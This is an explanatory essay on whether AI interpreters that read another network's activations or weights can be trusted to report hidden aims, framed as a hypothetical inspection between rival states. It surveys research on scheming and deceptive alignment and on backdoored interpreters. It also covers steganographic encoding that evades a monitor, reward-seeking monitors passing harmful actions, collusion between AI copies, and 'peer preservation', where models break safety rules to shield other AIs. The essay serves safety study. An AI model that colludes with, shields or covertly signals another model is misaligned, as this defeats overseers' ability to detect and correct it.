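# Can an AI interpreter without long-term goals still be manipulated by, or collude with, the model it inspects?

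## Interpreters, and four ways their reports can be false

An AI interpreter is an AI system that reads another neural network's weights or internal activity and reports what that network represents or aims at. Researchers build interpreters because people cannot directly read the numbers that make up a neural network. Developers already use them on their own models before release. Rival states might one day use them on each other's models, and an unreliable interpreter would then be a security risk, since it might side with the model it inspects or be deceived by something planted in the data. One proposal is to give the interpreter a single narrow task and no long-term goals, so that it would have nothing to gain from a conspiracy.

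Suppose State B has trained a powerful network and plans to deploy it. State B is the host, which means it owns the network and runs it on its own territory. Its rival, State A, is the inspecting side and must decide whether the network would pursue a hidden aim after deployment. To answer that question, State A relies on an interpreter, which examines the network (the inspected model) and answers yes or no. A "no" is a clean report, and State A then lets the deployment go ahead.

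AI developers already worry about hidden aims of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system pursues a long-horizon goal that its developers do not want, knows that they do not want it, and appears benign while they evaluate it. Hiding aims from overseers in order to pursue them later is also called scheming. A scheming network would pass ordinary tests of its behaviour, because passing them serves its goal. State A therefore has a reason to look inside the network, whether the aim arose by accident in training or State B's engineers put it there.

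### Weights, activations and activation oracles

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, so they change with the input. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers then computes a long list of numbers for every token.

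State B could hand over all of these numbers and State A's engineers would still learn very little, because the weights carry out procedures that came from training and that nobody wrote. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers with specialised tools needed a few hours to understand the steps behind a prompt of only tens of words, and that the tools captured only a fraction of the computation. A deployed network handles far more text than that, so researchers have turned to using other AI systems to interpret it.

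An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) started with a copy of the base model from which the inspected model descends, and trained it on about a million examples with known answers. In some examples, the oracle had to identify a model's instructions from activations alone. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the passage whose activations were recorded. Training changed only a small set of added weights and took 10 hours on a single high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters.

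To inspect a network, the researchers run it on a text of their choosing and record its activations at a layer about halfway through. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains a row of placeholder tokens, one for each recorded activation, followed by a question in ordinary words. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation to the numbers at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

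Here v is the recorded activation, h is what the oracle had computed at the placeholder, and the double bars denote a vector's magnitude. The formula rescales v to the magnitude of h so that activations from different sources arrive at a consistent size. The oracle's remaining layers process the sum as usual, and the oracle writes an answer. In one demonstration, the inspected model had learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it. Given that model's activations and asked what the word might be, the oracle named it, though oracles fail at this task more often than they succeed.

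Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on activations from the base model only, then applied it to altered versions of that model without further training. State A therefore does not need an example of a scheming network to train on. Other models can also serve as readers, but Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that a model explains its own computations better than a different model does, so State A would want a copy of State B's base model. Its interpreter would then be closely related to the network under inspection.

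*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural-language autoencoder, which pairs one model that turns an activation into text with another that rebuilds the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild. A weight oracle is a language model that reads another network's raw weights. So far, *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) has shown this only for toy networks of about 2,000 parameters.

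Reading a network's weights is attractive because it does not depend on the choice of input. Activations show only what the network computes on the texts it was given. If the network has a backdoor, which is built-in behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present, activations recorded without the trigger may show no trace of it. State A wants to know how the network will behave after deployment, on inputs its inspectors have never seen.

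### Myopic training, myopic cognition and non-agentic systems

The phrase "no long-term goals" can refer to how developers trained an interpreter, how the finished system makes decisions, or whether it tries to bring anything about at all.

Myopic training rewards only the immediate output and not its later effects. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, the usual objective is to maximise

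r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define myopic optimisation as the case in which γ is zero, so that only r₀ remains. Myopic cognition, by contrast, is decision-making that gives no weight to anything after the present task, and it is a property of the finished system. A non-agentic system produces answers without choosing them for their effects on the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate honest prediction of what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. They hope to obtain an honest predictor through consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a system's deployed outputs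 never influence which system the training selects.

Myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes the incentive reinforcement learning provides for multi-step schemes but cannot rule out that a system pursues them anyway. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had simple learners play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating lowered a learner's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. With γ at zero a learner should always defect, and the simplest algorithms did. But Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs at that setting. The learner seldom changed its action between rounds, so most of its cooperative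 moves came right after other cooperative moves, when rewards were higher, and its estimates credited the current move with a benefit that the previous one had earned. These learners were tiny, and what they did barely counts as cognition, but the experiment shows that training only on immediate reward can still produce behaviour that favours later reward.

A system with myopic cognition can still be an agent. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that cares only about an overseer's approval of its present action. This agent has a motive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry now, even though it doesn't care about the future. The equivalent for an interpreter is writing a report to please whoever grades it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their myopic training method removes an agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but leaves its incentive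 to influence the approval it receives for the current step.

A system can also be non-agentic without being short-sighted. One example is a language model that has only learned to predict text people have already written. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that predicting the next move in a chess game may require working out how the opponent will respond several moves later. The model uses those later moves heavily, but only as evidence about the next one. Its training is not strictly myopic either, because it improves accuracy over the whole passage, and some of the computation at an early word helps predict later words. But the model's outputs cannot change the text it is trained to predict, so training does not reward the model for steering events. Models do plan within a text. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes before it began the second line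 of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed the concept "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

The chess example also applies to State A's interpreter, which must reason about the future because its task is to predict what State B's network will do after deployment. State A needs the interpreter to have no preference about that future. An interpreter "without long-term goals" might not meet this requirement, because it could still have a goal within a single inspection.

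### Four causes of a false clean report

Suppose State B's network has a hidden aim and the interpreter answers "no". State A cannot tell from the answer whether the cause was collusion, manipulation, sabotage by the builder or honest error. Only collusion requires the interpreter to have goals, so removing its goals can protect State A against collusion at most.

In collusion, the interpreter gives a false report because its own decision-making favours cooperating with the inspected model. It reads State B's network correctly, finds the hidden aim, and answers "no" anyway, perhaps because it shares the aim or expects something in return. The inducement may be small. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that other misaligned AIs could easily win over many systems that seek such things as reward or deployment, because so little would satisfy them. Redwood Research discusses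 this as manipulation, but an interpreter won over in this way would report falsely because of its own wants, which makes it collusion in the sense that matters to State A.

Two colluding systems may also need a way to communicate while State A is watching. They could use a steganographic signal, which is a message hidden in data that looks ordinary to anyone without the key or convention for reading it. Such signals can emerge without anyone designing them. In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model processed loan applications while a monitor checked for references to the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode the nationality in a form that the monitor missed. This shows that training can produce the necessary skill, although the model used the encoding for its own later decision rather than to collude with another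 system.

Manipulation is a false report caused by something placed in what the interpreter reads, whatever the interpreter's goals. Suppose the activations of State B's network look, to this particular interpreter, like those of a harmless one. The interpreter then answers "no", as its training prepared it to do. State B's engineers may have arranged this, or the network may have come to do it by itself. The inspected model may have many goals, but the interpreter needs none to be misled, much as a thermometer next to an ice pack gives the wrong room temperature.

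In sabotage by the builder, the fault is in the interpreter's own weights. For example, State A might lack the expertise to make an interpreter and accept one from State B, or train its own from a base model that State B supplies. State B could have built in a backdoor, so that the interpreter answers all of State A's test cases correctly but answers "no" whenever a certain pattern appears in the activations. The interpreter needs no motive for this, since State B has one. There is no sharp boundary between this and manipulation, because someone must also place the pattern where the interpreter will read it. The distinction still matters because State A could avoid this sabotage by building its own interpreter from materials it trusts, whereas manipulation can defeat even an interpreter that State A built with care.

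An honest error occurs when the interpreter is wrong even though nobody has interfered. The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues concerns goals that arise inside a predictor, and it does not cover harm from honest but uncoordinated mistakes. Present interpreters make many such mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on the Qwen family of models frequently answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one such oracle did no better than chance, although the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" were still informative. A clean report from an oracle with this habit would be nearly worthless to State A, which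 would have received the same "no" about a harmless network and a scheming one. Bauer and colleagues recommend asking open-ended questions repeatedly and keeping only the answers that agree, but this removes scattered guesses and does not correct a habitual "No".

When natural-language autoencoders err, they tend to invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, given a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might mention a king who does not appear in it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that under the established training recipe, explanations add more unsupported details as training goes on, even while they become more useful for predicting what the model will do. An invented detail could as easily raise a false alarm about State B's network as hide a real aim.

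Some honest errors may come from the question rather than the interpreter. The designers may have taught the interpreter to recognise the aims they thought of, and State B's network may have one they did not anticipate. State A is also asking what the network would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, and the activations may contain little information about that. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether an autoencoder could tell that a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. To get this right, the autoencoder has to convey whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Improving the method raised scores on most of their other tests but not on this one, and training beyond an early stage did not help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information may not be in the activations at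 all, in which case a better interpreter of the same activations would not help State A.

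## The argument that an interpreter without long-term goals cannot collude

Before State A relies on a clean report, it would like to rule out collusion. The case for a short-sighted interpreter has three premises:

1. Colluding costs the interpreter something now and benefits it only later.
2. The interpreter gives the later benefit no weight.
3. State A can know that premise 2 is true.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, the interpreter will not collude. State A also needs premise 3, because an interpreter with secret long-term goals could pass every test that a short-sighted one passes, so we could not tell them apart by a good record.

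### When a false report pays

Suppose State A scores every report, and a false one costs the interpreter c points on average. If the inspected network gets through, it will later do something worth V points to the interpreter. A discount d, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later point counts beside a present one. (It does the same job as γ in reinforcement learning, applied once to the whole later benefit.) Collusion pays only if

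dV > c

If c = 0.1 and V = 1,000, even a very short-sighted interpreter with d = 0.01 values the later benefit at 10 points and gives up only 0.1 to get it. Collusion stops benefiting the interpreter only when d falls to c/V, which is 0.0001. With d = 0, the later benefit is worth nothing to the interpreter, so a false report loses it 0.1 points however large V is. The argument therefore needs an interpreter that ignores the future completely, because a large enough V makes up for any d above zero, and a network that aims to seize power could have a great deal to offer.

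The size of c depends on how often State A catches false reports. If State A deducts one point for each false report it catches, and catches one in ten, c is 0.1. If it catches none, c is zero, and with d = 0 both sides of the inequality are zero. The interpreter is then indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so even a leftover habit of answering "no" can determine what it reports.

State A could easily end up in this position. It can check answers about test networks in which its own engineers have planted an aim, but it can't check an answer about State B's network until that network acts, perhaps years later. Tests still help if the interpreter can't distinguish them from real inspections. If one inspection in every hundred is a test, and failing it carries a one-point penalty, c is 0.01, which is enough when d is exactly zero. But an interpreter that can recognise real inspections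 faces no penalty in them. Redwood Research considers it quite unclear how a reward-seeking system would behave once it had striking evidence that no reward was available.

Answering "no" can even benefit the interpreter. Redwood Research warns that a monitor that seeks reward may let a harmful action through if careful inspection would not reveal the harm and approval is likely to score better. State A would create the same incentive if its graders marked down every alarm they could not confirm. The interpreter would then gain immediately from answering "no", contrary to premise 1, and its indifference to the future would not stop it from doing so.

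Developers could settle the interpreter's score years later, once it is clear what State B's network was aiming at. This would again deter lying, but it would also give the interpreter a stake in the future. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) warns that if developers go back and edit the reward for an earlier task, a system may come to care about what happens to its recorded score indefinitely. More and harder tests are a safer way to raise c. Redwood Research expects most reward-seeking systems to try their best in training, which would let developers train them to produce convincing examples of misbehaviour for a monitor to catch.

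### Why a short-sighted system would report another

Evan Hubinger thinks researchers can describe a kind of short-sighted agent that is capable of powerful work and never has a reason to deceive. His example is a system whose only goal is to imitate a particular person on the question in front of it. If that person would never deceive, neither would the imitation, as long as the design also rules out superrational cooperation, in which systems cooperate because they expect to reason alike. The system would still need to fully understand long-term planning, since people plan. Hubinger accepts that such a system would by default be liable to pursue long-term goals of its own, and he regards training one that doesn't as the hardest part of the problem. His argument therefore supports the claim that a short-sighted interpreter of this kind would be honest, but it doesn't assure State A that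 its interpreter is short-sighted.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by asking what scheming requires. The system must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the episode (the period over which training pushes it to do well), and believe that scoring well now will later bring power to itself or other AI systems. A system with no goals beyond the episode fails the second requirement. For example, if no AI system could seize power for at least six months and each episode is shorter than that, a system that wants only reward within the episode has no incentive to help with a takeover. If it could earn more reward by giving people evidence that other AI systems were planning one, it would have an incentive to do so.

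State A calls for just this behaviour from its interpreter, and Redwood Research applies the same reasoning to monitors. One reward-seeking copy of a model would report another to gain reward for itself, because neither cares about the other's reward. Hiding the other's misbehaviour would risk a low score and bring no benefit. Redwood Research still regards collusion as possible, for example if someone promises the monitor a reward, or if the monitor wants to stay in deployment. A monitor that wants to stay in deployment might keep quiet because a scandal could lead developers to withdraw the whole model. Premise 2 does not hold for this monitor, because it cares about something beyond its present task.

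Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates the role of the future with a game. Each day, two agents can each steal a cookie worth 1 point. Either agent can stop the other's theft, which earns the one who intervenes 1 point and costs the thief 2. If they meet only once, stopping the thief always pays, so neither should steal. If they meet every day, both can steal in peace by leaving each other alone. An agent that breaks this truce collects 2 points that day, one for its own cookie and one for stopping the other's. Suppose the other agent then never lets it steal again. Keeping the truce is worth

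1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which exceeds 2 only if γ is above one half. With γ at zero, the truce fails on the first day. An interpreter that exposes State B's network is like the agent that stops the thief.

Christiano then rules out repeated meetings, binding promises and other routes to cooperation one at a time, and shows that new ones keep appearing. He would not count on agents with conflicting long-term goals to do anything except pursue some combination of those goals. He worries less about agents that care only about their next payoff, because each of their decisions comes, in effect, from a separate small agent with little ability to carry out a complex plan.

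His main reason for doubting that collusion is inevitable is the way training works. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly makes small changes to a network that reduce its error. In round i the current version of the network, fᵢ, receives an input Bᵢ, and ℓ measures its error. On convex problems, which have no false low points where the search can get stuck, the total error over n rounds satisfies

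Σ ℓ(fᵢ(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) ≤ Σ ℓ(f′(Bᵢ), Bᵢ) + R(n)

Here f′ is any fixed alternative network, and R(n) grows more slowly than n. For State A, the inputs are activations from test networks. If an honest interpreter would have made fewer errors on those same activations, training cannot keep producing a dishonest one for long. This is true even if lying would have led to easier inputs later, because both interpreters are compared on the same inputs.

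This supports premise 2 better than an assumption about the interpreter's character does, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano acknowledges that the simplest way to do well at many tasks might be a sophisticated agent with a tendency to collude, though he sees little reason to expect this. The guarantee also covers only inputs that State A can score, so it does not rule out an interpreter that behaves differently in real inspections.

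### Evidence that an interpreter is short-sighted

State A could start by looking at how the interpreter was trained, but Carlsmith warns against relying on what developers call an episode. They may call each inspection an episode while the training algorithm still favours behaviour whose benefits come in later episodes, as happened with the Q-learners of Krueger and colleagues. State A would have to work out which consequences influence the training updates. Bengio and colleagues try to settle that question by design, with consequence-invariant training.

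Even a short episode does not guarantee short-sighted goals. Training penalises a long-term goal when it leads the system to give up present reward, and Carlsmith suggests that developers could search for such cases. But a goal may have no natural time limit, and training does not push against such a goal if it never reduces reward. Carlsmith roughly estimates a 25 percent chance of scheming in a capable, goal-directed model that developers train by standard methods on varied, lengthy real-world tasks. He thinks shorter tasks may reduce the risk, so an interpreter with one brief task should be less likely to scheme. Short inspections also help because a system in a long episode can have reason to hide its aims from its overseers even if it cares about nothing beyond the episode's end.

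Carlsmith also describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system reward for revealing unwanted behaviour. A system that wants only reward within the episode will accept. A schemer may decline because it expects to gain more by appearing well behaved. But State A openly prefers short-sighted interpreters, and a schemer that knew this could accept the offer to look short-sighted. Honest tests might therefore catch only schemers that misjudged what State A was looking for.

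### Drexler's conditions for avoiding collusion

State A may never be certain that d is zero, so it has reason to look for protection that works even if d isn't zero. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* lists short-sighted AI separately from "checks and balances", in which AI systems critique and supervise one another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) supports checks and balances by arguing that designers can readily prevent collusion, even among question-answering systems of superhuman ability, because collusion needs conditions that designers control. The table compares his conditions with State A's position.

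| | Easier to collude | Harder to collude | State A's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that must take part | Few | Many | One interpreter and one network |
| Effect of a single refusal | Small | Collusion fails | Collusion fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | High, if both descend from State B's base model |
| Communication | Free | Few, limited channels | One way, from the network to the interpreter |
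| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible | Single, if State A resets the interpreter each time |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Partly under State A's control |

Drexler adds that good engineering tends to produce the conditions that make collusion harder anyway. Developers commonly apply a fixed model to one problem after another, so it decides each case with no memory of the last. They also have practical reasons to use different systems to propose answers and to criticise them. State A's arrangement does well on memory and communication but badly on the number of systems and how similar they are. State A could improve both by building several interpreters in different ways.

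Suppose State A runs 20 interpreters and blocks deployment if any one of them reports a hidden aim. An interpreter that lies gains V only if the other 19 lie too. If each of them would lie with probability one half, independently of the rest, the chance that all 19 do is about 1 in 524,000. The expected later benefit to the interpreter then falls from 1,000 points to about 0.002, well below the 0.1 points it loses by lying. Collusion would leave it worse off even with d = 1, when it cares about the future as much as the present. But if the 20 interpreters are copies that always answer alike, they all lie whenever one does, and the expected benefit is 1,000 points again.

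In an online discussion with Drexler, the researcher Adam Jermyn said he thought copies of the same AI system were reasonably likely to collude and that he knew of no way to prevent it. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler concedes that copies will give identical and possibly deceptive answers to identical inputs. He proposes treating a group of copies as a single source of information where necessary, and giving many roles to systems that are not copies. By that standard, 20 copies of one interpreter would count as one source of information for State A.

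Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, made a broader objection in the same discussion. He saw a certain hubris in expecting to stop 20 systems far more intelligent than people from cooperating when they would all do better by it. Each could estimate how the others think, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. Their goals could differ, as long as they were not exact opposites. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that the 19 decisions in the calculation above would be independent, however differently State A had built the interpreters.

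Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach would take something like a theorem, and that general remarks about "smart entities" were not enough. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so a failed arrangement does not refute him. That logic is sound, but State A also has to know that its own arrangement is one of those that work. Jermyn similarly complained that people must choose between approaches based on evidence of which are likely to succeed.

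Yudkowsky accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what such systems could do that would matter. Drexler answered that systems he would not call weak could excel at tasks with limited time and resources, such as engineering design or testing a plan for flaws. Reading one network and answering one question is such a task. Drexler also denies that his argument assumes limited intelligence. He treats intelligence as a capacity for solving problems and distinguishes it from a mind with aims of its own. He offers language models as an example of systems that can simulate agents without fitting the usual picture of an agent.

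Another of Yudkowsky's remarks applies more directly to interpreters. He would rather build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem than several that watch each other for deception, because the watchers must think about other minds and how those minds deceive. Any sign that the engineering system was thinking about minds could set off an alarm. State A cannot use that alarm because the interpreter's whole job is to think about another AI system's aims, so narrowing its task does not keep it away from this dangerous subject.

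Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, disagrees with Yudkowsky for different reasons than Drexler does. He argues that developers do not have to rely on AI systems' incentives, because they can use gradient descent to select systems that compete well. For instance, they can search for a system that raises compelling objections to another's proposals. In his view, collusion would defeat this method only if both the systems were inclined to cooperate and no activity that developers could check and select for worked as a safeguard. State A can use this method wherever it knows the right answer, which again means on its test networks.

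Christiano also doubts that early AI systems will cooperate by reading each other's code. He thinks they will be too messy for that and will have to study one another much as people do. His argument is less reassuring for State A, because State A is building a system that can read another network. However, State B's network normally learns nothing about the interpreter from being inspected, so it would have to guess whether the interpreter was willing to cooperate, and on what terms.

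### The scope of the conclusion

If all three premises hold, State A can rule out the usual form of collusion, in which the interpreter gives a false report in exchange for some later benefit. Manipulation, sabotage by the builder and honest error remain possible, since none of them depends on the interpreter weighing V against c. Suppose each of these four causes would hide a scheming network in 5 of every 100 inspections, and no two ever coincide. Removing collusion would then reduce false clean reports from 20 to 15 per 100 inspections.

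## The formal case for a predictor with no goals, and what it leaves out

State A can test an interpreter after training, but one with secret goals could pass every test. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants a training process that is very unlikely to produce such goals. It calls the proposed system Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea, and Bengio and colleagues turned part of it into a mathematical argument in 2026. State A needs an interpreter that can forecast deception without practising it, and their work is the most developed case that an AI system can do this.

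The main component is the Predictor, a network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. For State A, x could be measurements of State B's network, and y could be "this network would pursue a hidden aim after deployment". The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, which starts from a prior view of how the world might work and updates it on a fixed dataset:

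Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a dataset of n records. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, but the formula doesn't depend on what people do with the answer. Training penalises the Predictor for departing from the posterior. Any actions come from ordinary, auditable code around the Predictor. This code includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

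### "Someone claimed x" and "x is true"

Ordinary language models learn by predicting human text, and people often write to persuade, flatter or deceive. A model that imitates the text may pick up the same habits. Bengio and colleagues would therefore relabel the data before training. Most records would take the form "this source claimed x", with a date and place. Only direct measurements, computed outputs and proven statements would take the form "x is true". For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A record that the society said this is accurate, and the Predictor can still give the claim itself a negligible probability.

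On many subjects the data consist almost entirely of claims, so the Predictor needs another way to learn what is true. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, training makes the Predictor assign a probability to x itself, as one possible explanation of the claim. A single fact can explain thousands of claims by different people, so Bengio and colleagues expect facts to be central to the best explanations. They have not proved this assumption, but they want to test it.

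Suppose State B's engineers write that their network has no hidden aim, and the network gives the same answer when asked. A model that imitates text might repeat this. The Predictor would instead estimate how likely these claims were under each explanation. It can consider the explanation that someone is lying without lying itself. If the prior probability of scheming is 10 percent, honest networks always deny having a hidden aim, and scheming ones deny it 99 percent of the time, then the denial lowers the probability of scheming only to 9.9 percent.

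### Training that ignores consequences

Relabelling addresses goals that a system might copy from people, while consequence-invariant training addresses goals that feedback might create. Under this second rule, nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the effects of its answers. State A would break the rule if it used several interpreters for a year and kept the one whose reports caused the fewest diplomatic disputes, or if it scored a report years later, once the network's aims had become known. It could instead add the later events to a new dataset, as evidence for training a future Predictor.

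The Predictor's score depends only on how well its answers fit a fixed target. This requirement is stricter than myopic training, which can still reward an output for pleasing whoever grades it.

The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and sometimes it has to. Suppose State A blocks deployment whenever the reported chance of misbehaviour is 10 percent or more, and State B's network has a 90 percent chance of misbehaving if it runs. If the Predictor reports 10 percent or more, State A blocks the network, which then never misbehaves. If it reports less, State A lets the network run, and the real chance is 90 percent. No report remains accurate once State A acts on it. State A can avoid this by asking how likely the network would be to misbehave if it were allowed to run, since that answer is 90 percent whatever State A decides. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson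 and colleagues similarly propose training the system on questions about what would happen if it gave a particular answer. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such questions is an open problem.

In other situations, any of several forecasts could come true if made, so a Predictor could steer events by choosing among them without ever being wrong. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. If the Predictor forecasts a probability from 25 to 75 percent for a step to the right, that becomes the actual probability. It could forecast 75 percent whenever the marker was below 5 and 25 percent whenever it was above, which would pull the marker towards 5.

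To exclude such steering, they define consequence-invariance as a symmetry. Let σ be any reshuffling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the Predictor with its answers reshuffled in the same way. The training objective J, which measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior, must satisfy

J(Q) = J(σQ)

On the number line, σ can swap left and right. Training then cannot favour a Predictor that pulls the marker towards 5 over one that pulls it towards −5, but it could still favour one that pulls it towards zero, because the swap leaves zero where it is. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist. Bengio and colleagues also concede that it is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour that its training had this property, so State A would need to see the training process itself.

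### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

Real training stops before the Predictor matches the posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues make a three-step safety argument about the errors that remain.

1. Serious harm takes coordination. The Predictor would have to underestimate danger on many questions in ways that fit together, or be very badly wrong on a few.
2. Among predictors with the same overall accuracy, very few have errors that form such a pattern.
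3. Training has no signal that points towards those few, so it should not seek them out.

To illustrate the scale of the second step, they imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 wrong "safe" judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence.

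The argument also has a geometric version. Suppose, using invented numbers, that predictors of equal accuracy spread their errors in random directions across a million questions, and that 100 of these questions matter for some harm. On average, those 100 questions account for one ten-thousandth of a predictor's squared error. If a predictor is dangerous only when those questions account for at least 1 percent, the formula puts the fraction of predictors that are dangerous below 10⁻⁷⁸⁰⁰. Real networks may not spread their errors so evenly. If training barely penalises the harmful errors, dangerous predictors could be much more common.

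The theorem sorts all possible predictors into bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same training loss. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with never releasing an answer. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
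- C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within any band.

At every step of training,

Pr(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most the starting fraction multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase it. This is because the dangerous fraction within each band can't exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands can't either.

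Suppose, to use invented numbers, that R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000. The probability of a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues say that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that R_shell is not small by finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band, but a failed search would not show that it is small. The theorem therefore gives State A a way to reason about the risk but no figure for it.

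State A's inspection also fits the first step badly, because a single wrong "no" may be enough to let a scheming network through. If one in 100 equally accurate predictors would make that error, R_shell is 0.01. With C_bad at 1,000, the bound is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. State A could ask 100 questions about the network and block deployment if any answer raised an alarm. If the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰ would get all 100 wrong. But the questions would all concern the same network, so whatever misled the Predictor on one could easily mislead it on the rest.

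### What the guarantee excludes

Bengio and colleagues list several conditions that their argument does not cover, and an inspection between rivals could involve all of them.

Adversarial queries are inputs designed to make the Predictor fail. State A's interpreter reads activations from State B's network, so State B has some control over every query. Relabelling partially protects against hostile text, because an instruction hidden in a document would reach the Predictor as a record of what a source wrote. But activations are measurements, and even an accurate record of them could mislead the interpreter.

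In an April 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and an opponent can always find a gap. His solution is for one developer to train both the guardrail and the agent it checks, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. State A can't do this because State B trains the network under inspection.

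The guarantee also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the dataset. If someone chose the data so that the posterior led to harm, a Predictor could match it perfectly and still be harmful. This matters to State A if its training examples come from a base model that State B supplied.

Third, the proof does not cover several Predictors interacting, so it would not apply to State A's 20 interpreters if their answers could influence one another.

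The last is beliefs the system cannot put into words. The Predictor can explain an answer with written statements that people can check, but its network may also represent things that no statement expresses. Getting a system to report everything it represents is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, so people can trust it when it is highly confident. On that view, State A should treat anything short of a confident "no" as a possible alarm.

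If State B builds the interpreter, the bound stops being useful. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training has no signal that favours dangerous predictors, but a hostile builder could add one. Suppose again that one random predictor in a trillion is dangerous, and that State B rewards predictors for clearing its own network. Nearly every predictor that training produces might then be dangerous. In that case C_bad must be about a trillion and the bound is about 1, so the theorem still holds but rules nothing out. State B could also train a great many predictors by the approved method and keep one that happened to clear its network, which is why the rule also covers the choice of which version to keep.

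### Interpreters built from existing language models

Developers usually make today's interpreters by further training an existing language model, typically one that has already been through reinforcement learning. The further training can come close to meeting the rule. Activation oracles, for instance, learn from fixed examples, so what happens after deployment does not affect their score. Natural-language autoencoders are a less clear case because training selects their explanations for their effect on a reader, though that reader is another network, not a person.

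The larger problem is that these interpreters start from existing language models, while the proof assumes a random starting network. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor does not begin as a pre-trained language model. An existing model may already have copied human motives from text, and reinforcement learning may have favoured outputs for their effects on the people who rated them. Nobody knows what fraction of such models would shield another AI system from inspection, but suppose it is one in 100. If training them as interpreters did not increase that fraction, C_bad would be 1, but the bound would still be one in 100.

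The risk may not be negligible, given a finding called "peer preservation", in which AI models break safety rules to protect other AIs. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation of human drives could explain this behavior. Bengio made the same point to 80,000 Hours, adding that it isn't clear how protecting other AIs would help a model achieve goals of its own. An interpreter with this tendency might shield State B's network even if it got nothing in return.

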